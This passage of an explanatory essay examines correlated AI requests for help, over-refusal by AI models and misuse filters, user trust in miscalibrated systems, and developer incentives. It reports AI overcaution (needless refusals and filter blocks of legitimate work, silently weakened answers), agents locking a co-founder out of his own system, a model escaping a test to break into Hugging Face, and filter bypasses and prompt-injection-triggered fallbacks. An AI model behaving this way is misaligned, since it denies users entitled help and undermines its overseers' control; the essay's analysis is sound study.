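The number of requests per car matters less than whether the cars ask at the same time. Suppose each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of asking for help in any given minute, and the staff can answer 20 requests a minute. If the requests are independent, about 8 arrive each minute, and almost never more than 20. Now suppose instead that all the cars ask in the same minute, once every hundred minutes. The average is still 8 requests a minute, but 800 arrive at once and the last car waits 40 minutes. Each car asks equally often in both cases, so a company that tested its cars one at a time would find no difference.

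Even a weak connection between the cars' doubts matters. If n cars each ask with probability p, and the correlation between any two of them is r, the variance of the number of requests per minute is

n × p × (1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1) × r).

The standard deviation is about 3 requests with no correlation and about 18 with a correlation of just 0.05. With an average of 8 requests, a capacity of 20 is much less likely to be enough in the second case.

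AI systems are especially prone to becoming unsure all at once, because a company usually deploys many copies of the same model with the same rules, and a situation that confuses one copy is likely to confuse the others. A software update could also cause a surge in requests for help, even without an outside event such as a blackout, because models differ widely in how readily they ask. If a company switches to a more cautious model, every copy starts asking more often on the same day.

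But when many cars are uncertain for the same reason, one answer can help them all. Someone who knew about the blackout could have settled the question for every car in the area, instead of one intersection at a time. According to Waymo's filing, its fix alerts staff when requests about dark signals suddenly increase and lets them mark a region as blacked out. With that information, the cars send fewer requests. This is safer than making the cars more confident everywhere, because it removes doubt only where someone has confirmed the cause.

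Waymo also intervened sooner in a later emergency. It reduced its fleet before heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November 2026 and paused the service at about 11 a.m. that day, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Still, one car blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down.

Earlier that month, Waymo's cars had made the opposite error. Three drove into an active construction closure on a freeway south of San Francisco, and another appeared to try to get around a police traffic break (KQED, *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026). California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways from 11 November, noting similar incidents in May. Waymo then paused freeway driving across the country (Aguilar Prieto, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, 2026).

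There is no evidence that the blackout fix, which concerned dark traffic signals, caused these incidents in construction zones. The cars needed to ask people less often at dark signals and be more cautious near construction zones, so making them more or less cautious overall could not have corrected both errors.

The three cars in the closure also suggest that copies of a system can share overconfidence as easily as doubt. Shared overconfidence may do more harm overall, because hitting a construction worker is usually far worse than answering a request late. But that danger grows roughly in proportion to the number of cars, whereas a few extra requests can multiply everyone's waiting time when the people answering them are near capacity.

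## What do needless refusals cost, and who pays?

A person whose request an AI system refuses may get no help at all. Over-refusal means declining a request that was legitimate and safe to fulfil. Either the model declines, or a separate misuse filter stops the request before the model can answer. With Anthropic's most capable models, the filters now seem to cause more of the problem than the models do.

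### Counting needless refusals

The usual test consists of harmless requests that sound harmful. A well-known example is "How do I kill a Python process?", which means stopping a running program. XSTest, published in 2024, established this format with 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones for comparison, and OR-Bench (2025) enlarged the harmless set to 80,000. Without the harmful prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

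Anthropic's models refuse very few harmless prompts. Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, refused 0.23% of those in the company's own test. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, reports that the model rarely refused harmless requests about sensitive topics. But it gave undesirable answers to harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, so a low refusal rate does not prove good judgement.

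Outright refusals of medical questions have almost disappeared. *HealMed* (HealMed Research Team, 2026) put 400 open-ended questions to four models in each of nine languages. GPT-4o, the oldest, refused 0.44% of questions across all languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06%, and Gemini 3 Flash refused none. *HealMed* counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained no substantive information, so a vague reply that sent the patient to a doctor might not have counted.

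Models that process audio do much worse. In *AOR-Bench*, Yang, Chun and colleagues (2026) combined harmful-sounding speech with background noise that revealed an innocent setting, such as a kitchen or a sports match. The 12 models they tested refused between 17.8% and 66.2% of these recordings. In emergency scenes, refusal rates ranged from 5% for Qwen2-Audio to 59% for GPT-Audio. The researchers designed the recordings to provoke refusals, so rates in ordinary use are probably far lower.

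Models with higher over-refusal rates were not always safer. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite refused harmless recordings most often and Qwen2-Audio least often, but the published scores imply that both refused about 83% of the harmful recordings, which had the same speech without the background sound. If Gemini had been as good as Qwen at telling the two kinds apart, it could have answered many more harmless recordings without answering more harmful ones.

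### The filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered any request that a filter flagged. A few security organisations got Mythos 5, the same model without the cybersecurity filter.

At the launch, Anthropic said that the filters triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and would sometimes catch harmless requests. That average doesn't show how often the filters affect any one profession. If 1% of all requests concern biology and a filter blocks only those, the overall rate is just 1%, but biologists can't use the model for biology at all.

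*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Vals AI, a testing company, saw refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Rob T. Lee, head of research at the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, found that Fable 5 sent his routine incident-response and forensic tasks to an older model, according to a CSO article that longform.social reposted.

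Some blocked requests had no apparent connection to danger. One user reported that nearly every session on his account switched to Opus 4.8 at the first message, even when he typed only "hello!", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Another user could not get help editing the résumé of a software security specialist.

Anthropic also limited Fable 5's help with building advanced language models, at first without telling users. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) drew attention to the passage in the system card that disclosed this. The company soon apologised and told Fortune (2026) that it would make the limits visible. Users who see a refusal can look for help elsewhere, but users who unknowingly receive a deliberately weakened answer may rely on it.

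The filters have changed several times since. The US government restricted access to the model on 12 June, after Amazon researchers found a way round the cybersecurity filter, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. When it returned on 1 July, a new filter blocked the researchers' technique more than 99% of the time but flagged harmless coding and debugging more often, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

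Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). In August it reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, mainly by defining harmless uses in more detail and retraining the biology filter. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually reach Fable 5, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not.

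Fable 5.1, released in September, let users search source code for vulnerabilities. Its filters made fewer mistakes than those on Fable 5 at launch, although Anthropic widened the margin of caution because the new model was more capable. In November, Fable 5.2 kept strong filters for both fields. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for the less restricted Mythos version, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

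Fable and Mythos are the same model, so comparing their scores shows how much the filters lower performance. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) points to a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line. Anthropic attributed the gap to the cybersecurity filter, though paddo says the tasks had nothing to do with cybersecurity.

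### How many needless blocks is one attack worth?

Suppose a model receives 10 million requests, 100 of which are attacks, meaning attempts to get help with serious harm. A filter catches 95% of the attacks and wrongly blocks 1% of everything else. It stops 95 attacks and blocks 99,999 legitimate requests, or about 1,053 for each attack it stops. The general formula is

needless blocks per attack stopped = (legitimate requests × false-block rate) / (attacks × detection rate).

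Attacks are so rare that even with this accurate filter, only about one in a thousand blocks stops an attack. Blocking reduces total harm only if stopping an attack prevents more than 1,053 times as much harm as a needless block causes. That break-even figure is very sensitive to the assumptions.

| Attacks in 10 million requests | Attacks caught | Legitimate requests blocked | Needless blocks per attack stopped |
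| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 95% | 1% | 10,526 |
| 100 | 95% | 1% | 1,053 |
| 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 105 |
| 100 | 95% | 0.1% | 105 |
| 100 | 98% | 3% | 3,061 |

A developer deciding whether to tighten a filter should compare the extra attacks it would stop with the extra legitimate requests it would block. The filter in the last row stops three more attacks than the one in the second row and blocks 199,998 more legitimate requests, or 66,666 for each extra attack stopped. The average of 3,061 blocked requests per attack stopped greatly understates the effect of that last step.

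Real detectors can be this accurate. In *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) had Claude Fable 5 assess the safety of each conversation after replying. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it flagged 94% of the conversations that a stronger classifier had marked as high priority and 78% of all those marked as potentially harmful. These percentages measure agreement with another AI system, which may miss attacks.

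Self-assessment flags conversations for monitoring without blocking the reply, so a false positive does not directly harm the user. At one minute each, reviewing 100,000 flags would take about 1,700 hours, but each assessment includes a priority score, so reviewers can start with the worst. Because the user already has the answer by then, monitoring is better suited to repeated misuse, which a developer can stop by closing an account, than to a single answer that could cause a catastrophe.

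### Mass-casualty biology and routine security work

The break-even sum refers to the harm that a block prevents, which is less than the harm of the attack if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. This is the main reason biology and routine security work may call for different filters. In the next table, the ratio is still 1,053 and a needless block costs the user $5 in lost time. All the dollar figures are invented.

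| | Routine security work | Mass-casualty biology |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average harm if the model helps an attacker | $50,000 | $10 million |
| Chance that a blocked attacker gets equal help elsewhere | 95% | 50% |
| Harm prevented by stopping one attack | $2,500 | $5 million |
| Cost of the needless blocks per attack stopped | about $5,300 | about $5,300 |
| Does blocking pay? | No | Yes, by a factor of about 950 |

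The $10 million is an average that includes many attackers who would fail. It corresponds to a one-in-100,000 chance of killing 100,000 people, with each death valued at $10 million. Even if only one of the 10 million requests came from a biological attacker, the benefit of blocking would still be nine or ten times the cost.

In the security column, the result depends on how many blocked attackers could get equal help elsewhere. If fewer than about 89% could, blocking would do more good than harm there too. A filter that blocks sophisticated attacks only the best models can carry out is therefore much easier to justify than one that blocks requests to find ordinary software flaws.

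Anthropic's own tests suggest that when one model refuses to work on ordinary flaws, users can easily turn to another. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities that the Amazon researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify. Every model Anthropic tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also demonstrate how to exploit the one flaw in question. The company described the work as routine and defensive. By that account, blocking it prevented little harm directly, while the new filter made everyday coding harder.

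The biological case has more support, but it is less certain than the table suggests. Anthropic says its assessments showed that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor capabilities unavailable anywhere else. It judged that the next version could help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon. It also judged, though not with full confidence, that this version could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

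In biology, a needless block may also cost far more than $5. A student can easily get an explanation of cell division from an older model, but a researcher designing a drug may lose weeks of work. If the average needless block cost $5,000, needless blocks would cost about $5.3 million for each attack stopped, and the biology filter would cost more than it saves under these assumptions. Letting vetted researchers use the unfiltered model would lower that cost without opening the model to everyone.

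### Who bears the cost

Security workers have an unusually strong complaint about needless refusals because their ordinary work resembles an attack. They take malicious software apart and write code to demonstrate flaws. In *The safety penalty*, Bianco (2026) argues that filters meant to protect the public slow defenders down while attackers choose models that do not refuse. He writes for Cisco Talos, a research group whose parent company sells security products and could gain if customers decided that general-purpose AI services were inadequate.

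Bianco's main example comes from July 2026, when an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The AI service that Hugging Face normally used refused to help analyse the break-in. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, but the change delayed its response, though Bianco doesn't say by how long. He points out that hosting such models is Hugging Face's business, and that most organisations could not have switched so quickly.

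Bianco also argues that open models have mostly caught up with the leading closed ones in reasoning. If so, filters on the closed models stop few attackers, but defenders who can switch to open models also lose little. If open models are still far behind, a block deprives whoever it hits of something valuable, whether that is an attacker or a defender refused needlessly. Both the benefit and the harm of a filter therefore depend on how good the alternatives are. Bianco's argument is most convincing for organisations that have good alternatives in principle but cannot set one up during an emergency.

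Users who switch to another model can also make other people less safe. A developer can monitor misuse only on its own service. If needless blocks drive a security team to a model it runs on its own computers, the developer can no longer detect a malicious employee on that team. *AIs Should Never Refuse Destructively* (hadad, 2026) adds that when refusals cause outages, businesses may leave careful developers for less careful ones, even ones with weaker models.

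People with no alternative may lose the most from a single refusal. Someone who speaks Zulu and has no doctor nearby cannot easily replace an AI system's answer. GPT-4o refused none of HealMed's English questions but refused eight in Zulu (2%) and six in Swahili (1.5%). These numbers are small, and GPT-5.4 refused none in either language.

For Zulu speakers, bad answers were a much larger problem than refusals. The HealMed team graded ten models, and 22.5% of their Zulu answers received a low safety score. That average includes small models that handle Zulu badly. Making those models more willing to answer would probably do their users more harm than good. Even for people who have no other source of help, an answer is better than a refusal only if it is good enough to act on.

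Needless refusals also harm some professionals more than others. A large drug company can apply for access to Mythos and wait. A small firm or an independent researcher may have more trouble proving that their work is legitimate, and a user with an urgent question has no time to apply. Blocked users bear most of this harm, while the benefit of stopping an attack goes mainly to people who never used the model.

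### The case for strict filters

Anthropic says it is cautious partly because the same work in biology can serve good and bad purposes. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen, for example, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic also says that skilled attackers can make a dangerous task look like ordinary research, so a filter that blocks only obviously dangerous requests would miss the people it is most important to stop.

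The company blocks some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and calls this a "safety margin". Many techniques for getting around a filter shift its boundary only slightly, so with a wide margin, a user who succeeds may reach only harmless material. This is the best answer to the objection that weaker models can do the same routine work, because blocking that work makes more dangerous capabilities harder to reach.

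There is some evidence that the filters are hard to defeat. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a whole range of harmful behaviour, and found none, but the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. These results concern the whole set of safeguards, so they do not show how much protection would remain with a narrower margin.

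Anthropic also says that waiting for a more precise biology filter would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the realistic alternative to using the older model 5% of the time was using it all the time. This is a good defence of the launch but a weaker defence of any particular needless block afterwards, because the developer can then choose between a wider and a narrower filter. The 85% cut in biology fallbacks came only two months after the launch.

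Developers' published policies for their models are less cautious than these filters. Anthropic's constitution says that unhelpfulness is never trivially safe, and OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, had a section in 2025 headed "Assume best intentions". These policies guide the model's judgement, but a filter can override it before the model replies. A developer can therefore train its model to avoid needless refusals and still sell a product that refuses needlessly.

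### Refusals that do damage

A user whose request is refused normally loses only time. In November 2026, users of the forum LessWrong discussed a case in which AI agents went further and locked a start-up's co-founder out of the company's own AI system for more than 24 hours. hadad calls such behaviour a "destructive refusal". Another example is an agent that writes notes to stop other copies of itself from completing a task.

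In a hypothetical case from hadad, a false alarm during maintenance leads an agent to lock a hospital's medical records while doctors are treating patients. The harm could be as bad as that from almost any wrong action. Such a lockout is a bold error, even if the suspicion behind it comes from excessive caution. It also breaks the assumption that a needless handover to a reliable fallback can waste only the time and effort of the handover.

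If an agent locks out users it suspects of serious wrongdoing, an attacker can plant a file that makes an innocent user look guilty. Attackers may also benefit when a filter switches the agent to an older fallback model. Hidden instructions about hacking on a web page can trigger that switch, and the older model may be easier to manipulate. According to paddo, every successful attack in Anthropic's own attack tests of Fable 5.1 ran on the fallback model.

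hadad recommends a plain refusal that tells the user what has happened. Decisions such as closing an account would be left to the company that provides the model. This would do little to help determined criminals, who can run an agent in an isolated environment where it has nothing important to lock.

The co-founder's colleague, simeon_c (2026), blames the lockout on training against misuse. *Further Meditations on the “Sorry Dave-idad, I’m afraid I can’t do that” Incident* argues that making models resist every attempt to obtain forbidden help also makes them hostile to users whose work is only distantly related to anything forbidden. This is plausible, but a single incident cannot establish it. simeon_c proposes a better test, which would measure whether models behave worse towards users as tasks get closer to cybersecurity.

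simeon_c would remove most cybersecurity safeguards but keep the biology classifiers, much as the two columns of the break-even table suggest. One of the proposed tests is flawed, however. It would count removal as clearly right if closed models enabled more than half of recent serious cyberattacks. If filters stopped 95 of 100 attacks and the other five all used closed models, that share would be 100%, even though the filters had worked well. Developers need to estimate how many attacks the filters prevented, and those attacks do not appear in a list of incidents.

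## Do users lose more trust in underconfident or overconfident systems?

Users usually lose more trust after a confident mistake than after a correct answer given with low confidence, but both kinds of miscalibration can harm their decisions about equally. Researchers measure trust by asking people to rate a system, letting them bet on its answers, or counting how often they take its advice. These measures can give different results, and none directly shows whether people decide better with the system's help.

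### When users take the number at face value

In an online experiment, 126 people guessed whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, with help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. They made a first guess, saw the AI's answer and stated confidence, and could then change their minds. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group. Participants did not learn which answers were right.

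In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers also told each group during ten practice photos whether its AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and showed which answers were correct. The table shows how much the AI's help raised people's accuracy in each experiment.

| AI's average confidence | Trust in its predictions, out of 7 (first experiment) | Accuracy gain, not told | Accuracy gain, told |
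| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% (underconfident) | 4.99 | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (calibrated) | 5.17 | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 5.22 | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

In the first experiment, underconfidence reduced the gain by 5.4 points and overconfidence by 4.7, a difference too small to mean much with 42 people per group. Fewer than a third of the people with a miscalibrated AI noticed the problem, and trust ratings did not differ significantly. People followed the AI's stated confidence, so they accepted wrong answers when it was overconfident and rejected right ones when it was underconfident.

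Telling people about the miscalibration made most of them aware of it but hardly improved their decisions. Those with the overconfident AI followed bad advice less often, but by the experiment's measure they also rejected more of the good advice (80%, up from 73%). People with either miscalibrated AI trusted its predictions less than people with the calibrated AI did, although all three AIs were equally accurate.

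Losing trust in the underconfident AI is backwards, because someone who learns that a system understates its accuracy should believe its answers more. One possible explanation for this reaction is that people judge an AI as they would a colleague and take hesitation as a sign of poor skill.

*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, by Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues, found that correct advice can do little good when it is given with low confidence. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles and a simulated AI that was right on half of them. People answered alone, then saw advice labelled with high, medium or low confidence. The advice raised accuracy by 20 points when the label matched its correctness, but by only 2 points when the label was misleading.

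When correct advice on a puzzle came with low confidence, people who had started with a wrong answer were about six times as likely to keep it as to switch. When the advice came with high confidence, most of them switched. Confident wrong advice had less effect, since most people who had started with the right answer kept it. People in a pilot test solved only about 26% of the puzzles alone, so most users had more to gain from good advice than to lose from bad advice. However, all participants saw the same puzzles in the same order, so differences between the puzzles may explain part of the result.

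People in this experiment also valued confidence more than calibration. On a four-point scale of usefulness, they rated high-confidence advice at 2.48 and low-confidence advice at 1.87. They rated calibrated advice at 2.21 and miscalibrated advice at 2.09. A developer who relied on such ratings could easily prefer an overconfident system.

*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams answering questions with two AI helpers, and also found that rejecting good advice was a more common error than following bad advice. Teams missed 3.9% of their opportunities to adopt correct help, and followed wrong advice in 1.7% of the cases where they had started with the right answer. The study did not vary the AIs' calibration, so it does not show the effect of miscalibration.

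### Learning to correct for the bias

People can learn to adjust for a biased AI if they quickly find out whether each answer was right. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then showed them which colour an AI had judged most common and how confident it was. People judged whether the AI was right and got immediate feedback. Each colour had the same number of dots, so people could improve only by learning what the confidence figures meant.

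| AI | Accuracy in the first 10 trials | Accuracy in the last 10 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher confidence when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

After 50 trials, people did as well with either biased AI as with the standard one. They found the reversed scale much harder, and 44% of that group never learned it well.

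To explain the learning, Li and Steyvers assume that people translate the stated confidence into their own belief about whether the AI is right:

log-odds of believed accuracy = b + w × log-odds of stated confidence.

Log-odds are the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, so they are zero at 50%. The number b is a person's baseline trust, and w measures how strongly their belief follows the AI's confidence. After each trial, baseline trust changes in proportion to the surprise:

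new b = old b + learning rate × (outcome − believed accuracy),

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. A similar rule updates w.

People started with a baseline trust of about 0.6, meaning that when the AI stated 50% confidence, they believed it was right about 65% of the time. This helped the group using the underconfident AI, whose answers at 50% confidence were nearly always right, but hurt the group using the overconfident AI, whose answers at that level were nearly always wrong. That probably explains why the second group started 7 points behind.

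Wrong answers were the most useful evidence about the overconfident AI because they showed that its confidence was too high. Among its users, the fitted learning rate for baseline trust was 0.46 after a wrong answer and 0.29 after a right one. For the underconfident AI, right answers given with modest confidence were the most useful evidence, and the rates were 0.14 after a wrong answer and 0.51 after a right one. With these average figures, one wrong answer at 50% confidence from the overconfident AI would lower users' belief that the next such answer is right from 65% to 58%. One right answer from the underconfident AI would raise that belief from 64% to 68%.

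This difference matters outside the laboratory because users can learn that an AI is underconfident only if they see its hesitant answers and find out that those answers were right. They never see an answer if the AI hands the question over, as the payroll company's assistant A does.

### After a run of confident mistakes

The AI in the dots experiment had the same bias throughout. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues, 2023) instead tested a short run of miscalibrated answers from an otherwise well-calibrated system. People saw 60 invented questions, each with an AI's answer and its confidence. They judged whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that judgement and then learned the result.

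A control group saw only ordinary answers, which were right 70% of the time and had higher confidence when right. Two other groups saw ten ordinary answers, then five miscalibrated ones, then 45 more ordinary ones. The five miscalibrated answers were wrong with 70% to 100% confidence in one group, and right with 10% to 40% confidence in the other.

The confident mistakes lowered the average bet to 5 cents, compared with 7 in the control group. People also became worse at judging whether the AI was right, doing so correctly 78% of the time compared with 89%. The hesitant right answers lowered bets much less, though still by more than chance would explain.

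Confident mistakes damaged trust much more than hesitant right answers did, but they reduced earnings only slightly more. Over the 45 questions that followed the five unusual answers, people earned an average of 5.2 cents per question in the control group, 4.2 after hesitant right answers and 4.0 after confident mistakes. Perhaps the hesitant right answers taught people to doubt the confidence figure without making them much less willing to bet, but the experiment did not test this.

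Dhuliawala and colleagues also varied the number of confident mistakes.

| Confident mistakes | Average bet after question 40 | Correct judgements up to question 40 | Correct judgements after question 40 | Earnings per question |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 6.8¢ | 92% | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.4¢ | 87% | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 82–84% over both periods | 82–84% over both periods | 5.0¢ |
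| 5 | 5.3¢ | 86% | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 80% | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.8¢ | 72% | 84% | 2.9¢ |

The drop in bets after a single mistake could have been chance. After five mistakes, people's ability to judge the AI eventually recovered almost to the control group's level, but they were still less willing to rely on it and bet less.

The distrust also spread from one subject to another. In a version that mixed trivia and mathematics, confident mistakes in one subject reduced bets on that subject by 0.94 cents and on the other by 0.53 cents.

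Dhuliawala and colleagues conclude that trust does not recover even after a long series of calibrated answers. However, the experiment took an average of 6.7 minutes, so the 45 answers that followed the miscalibrated ones took about five minutes. That is too short to show whether distrust would last until the next day. The comparison between the two kinds of miscalibration is also slightly uneven, because one group saw five extra wrong answers and the other saw five extra right ones. Some of the lost trust may be a reaction to the wrong answers themselves, regardless of the system's confidence.

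### Steady and changing biases

The three experiments are compatible because they gave people different chances to learn. With no feedback, people accepted the confidence figure as stated, and overconfidence and underconfidence did about equal harm. With immediate feedback and a steady bias, people could learn to correct for it, and the harm nearly disappeared. After a short run of confident mistakes, people learned that the figure was unreliable but not how to correct it, so they became cautious about everything.

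Everyday users of AI are rarely in the second situation. They often learn late, or never, whether an answer was right, and a model's bias can change with the subject. GPT-5-mini, for example, was underconfident on loans but overconfident on toxic comments. Someone who learned from the loans to trust it more than its behaviour suggested would be badly misled on the comments.

The errors people punish also depend on the errors they notice. In the experiment with gauges and alarms, false alarms did more damage than misses, the reverse of what the betting game suggests. People can see a false alarm at once, but they have a harder time noticing a chatbot's needless hesitation than its confident mistakes.

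### Hedges and missing answers

Chatbots rarely attach a percentage to their answers. More often, they hedge by adding a phrase that expresses doubt, or they give no answer. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges in conversations between people and an AI. When the researchers hedged all the AI's wrong statements and none of its correct ones, people's acceptance of the wrong statements fell from 59% to 34%, while their acceptance of the correct ones hardly changed.

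The hedges were less accurate when they were based on the AI's own estimate of its uncertainty, with only 69% falling on errors. Acceptance of correct statements dropped from 87% to 49% when they were hedged. Acceptance of hedged errors dropped only from 57% to 41%, which could have been chance, while acceptance of unhedged errors rose slightly, from 56% to 62%. Needless hedges can therefore make people reject correct information, and leaving an error unhedged may make people more likely to accept it.

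Withholding advice altogether can have the opposite effect on some users. Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, gave 455 people eight decisions about personal finance. The AI advised one group on every decision but gave the other group no advice on two of them. Instructions had told the second group that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to help. In fact, the researchers chose the two decisions at random, and the AI had no need to withhold its advice because it would have been sound.

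Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about finance accepted it 53.3% of the time if their AI had sometimes withheld advice earlier, and 38.2% of the time if it had not. Among everyone else, the rates were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the benefit to people needing less effort to compare the AI's advice with their own judgement.

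Another possible explanation is that the other group's AI irritated confident users by recommending an alternative in the two cases where the first group's AI stayed silent. That alternative was sometimes no better than what the user had already chosen. Users also got no feedback, so they could not discover that the silences were needless and hold that against the AI.

People may dislike refusals even when the alternative is a wrong answer. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 599 people each rated 18 responses. They were most satisfied with correct answers, then with false ones, and least satisfied with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction only when refusals were infrequent.

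People rated the answers of a system that refused some questions as no more accurate than those of a system that always replied. This weakens the argument that a cautious system gradually builds trust in the answers it does give, at least when people see 18 responses and have nothing at stake.

### Users who leave

Participants in experiments are paid to stay to the end, so these results can't show whether people would abandon the system. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide more direct evidence in *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT*. They analysed 10,536 messages that 36 undergraduates exchanged with ChatGPT between December 2022 and January 2024, and looked for events that predicted how much each student used it the following week.

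ChatGPT's statements of what it could not do predicted about as large a drop in use as its wrong or inconsistent answers. A typical (one-standard-deviation) increase in these statements predicted about 12 fewer messages, compared with about 9 fewer for wrong or inconsistent answers. The same increase in apologies, in which ChatGPT admitted a mistake, predicted about 31 more messages. Ammari and colleagues suggest that a student can challenge a wrong answer and get a correction, but has nothing to correct after a refusal. Apologies without a correction did not help much, however. In one conversation, ChatGPT apologised in 15 turns without fixing the student's code, and the student gave up.

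A second analysis, of how long students kept using ChatGPT before they stopped, seems to suggest the opposite. Both wrong answers and stated limitations were associated with longer use. Heavy users encounter more failures because they use the system more, so this is weak evidence that failures keep people interested. Many of the stated limitations, such as being unable to see an image, were also real at the time and not signs of underconfidence. With only 36 students and early versions of ChatGPT, the study cannot settle which kind of error drives more people away.

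Some users say that confident mistakes have not changed their trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about false answers from chatbots, 49% reported no change in trust, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Several said they trusted a chatbot for everyday questions but checked it when the answer mattered. One reported 100% trust when an error would be acceptable and 70% to 80% when the answer had to be right.

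The largest bet in Dhuliawala and colleagues' game was 10 cents, and Li and Steyvers paid one cent for a correct judgement, so it is risky to apply the experiments to medicine or other high-stakes work. After seeing one dangerous mistake, a doctor might check every later answer or stop using the system. Constant hedging might have the same effect even if the doctor never sees the system make a mistake.

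To compare how much trust users lose in each case, a company would have to randomly assign them to a cautious or bold version of a system and track them for months, including those who quit. If it measured only the people who stayed, it would miss the users who had lost the most trust.

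## Does whoever sets the threshold bear the harm of a wrong one?

The company that sets an AI system's threshold usually bears only part of the harm from wrong actions and part of the harm from needless handovers, and other people bear the rest. If it bears a larger share of one harm than of the other, it has a reason to choose the wrong threshold even when the system is perfectly calibrated.

### A developer who bears part of each cost

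In the payroll example, a handover costs 1 and a wrong answer costs 4, so the right threshold is 75%. Now suppose the assistant's developer bears a share a of the handover cost and a share b of the error cost. Its own costs are lowest if the assistant acts whenever

p > 1 − (a × c_l)/(b × c_w).

A developer that bears all of the loss from errors but only a fifth of the loss from handovers will choose a threshold of 95%. If it instead bears a fifth of the loss from errors and all of the loss from handovers, the formula gives a threshold below zero, so the assistant always acts. The table uses the earlier mix of 800 questions, with the assistant right 85% of the time on 700 of them and 65% of the time on the other 100.

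| Developer bears | Threshold it chooses | Its own cost at 75% | Its own cost at its chosen threshold | Total cost to everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of both costs | 75% | 104 | 104 | 520 |
| All of the error cost, a fifth of the handover cost | 95% | 440 | 160 | 800 |
| A fifth of the error cost, all of the handover cost | None (always acts) | 184 | 112 | 560 |

The developer in the second row saves itself 280 and raises everyone else's costs by 560. The developer in the last row does less damage only because the assistant should answer most of these questions. If most of them were harder, always answering would do more damage than handing everything over.

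The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two shares. A developer that bears a hundredth of each harm still chooses 75%, but has little reason to pay for a more accurate system.

### What pushes developers each way

Liability and bad publicity push developers towards caution because a wrong action often has a victim who can sue or talk to a reporter. *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”* (Takáts, 2006) gives the example of product warnings. A manufacturer that omits a warning may face a lawsuit from an injured customer. Nobody sues over an unnecessary warning, even though customers stop reading warnings when there are too many.

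But companies also have reasons to make their AI systems bolder. A customer who keeps getting refusals may try a competitor, and guessing raises scores on many benchmarks. In customer service and office work, the strongest reason is probably saving on labour, because a company that replaces staff with an AI system still has to pay someone to handle each question the system hands over.

The developer's incentive depends on who provides the fallback. A chatbot that sends a user to a doctor costs its developer almost nothing, because the patient and the doctor do the extra work. Waymo pays its remote assistants, so it has a reason to reduce its cars' requests for help, but it does not bear the harm when a waiting car delays an ambulance. The same developer could therefore be too cautious with medical questions and too bold with refunds, if it pays the staff who would otherwise handle them.

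### Why banks report too much

Banks have faced one-sided penalties for decades. In the United States, they can be fined tens of millions of dollars for failing to report a suspicious transaction to the government, but there is no fine for reporting a legal one. One false report was about Bob Dole, a former Senate majority leader and presidential candidate.

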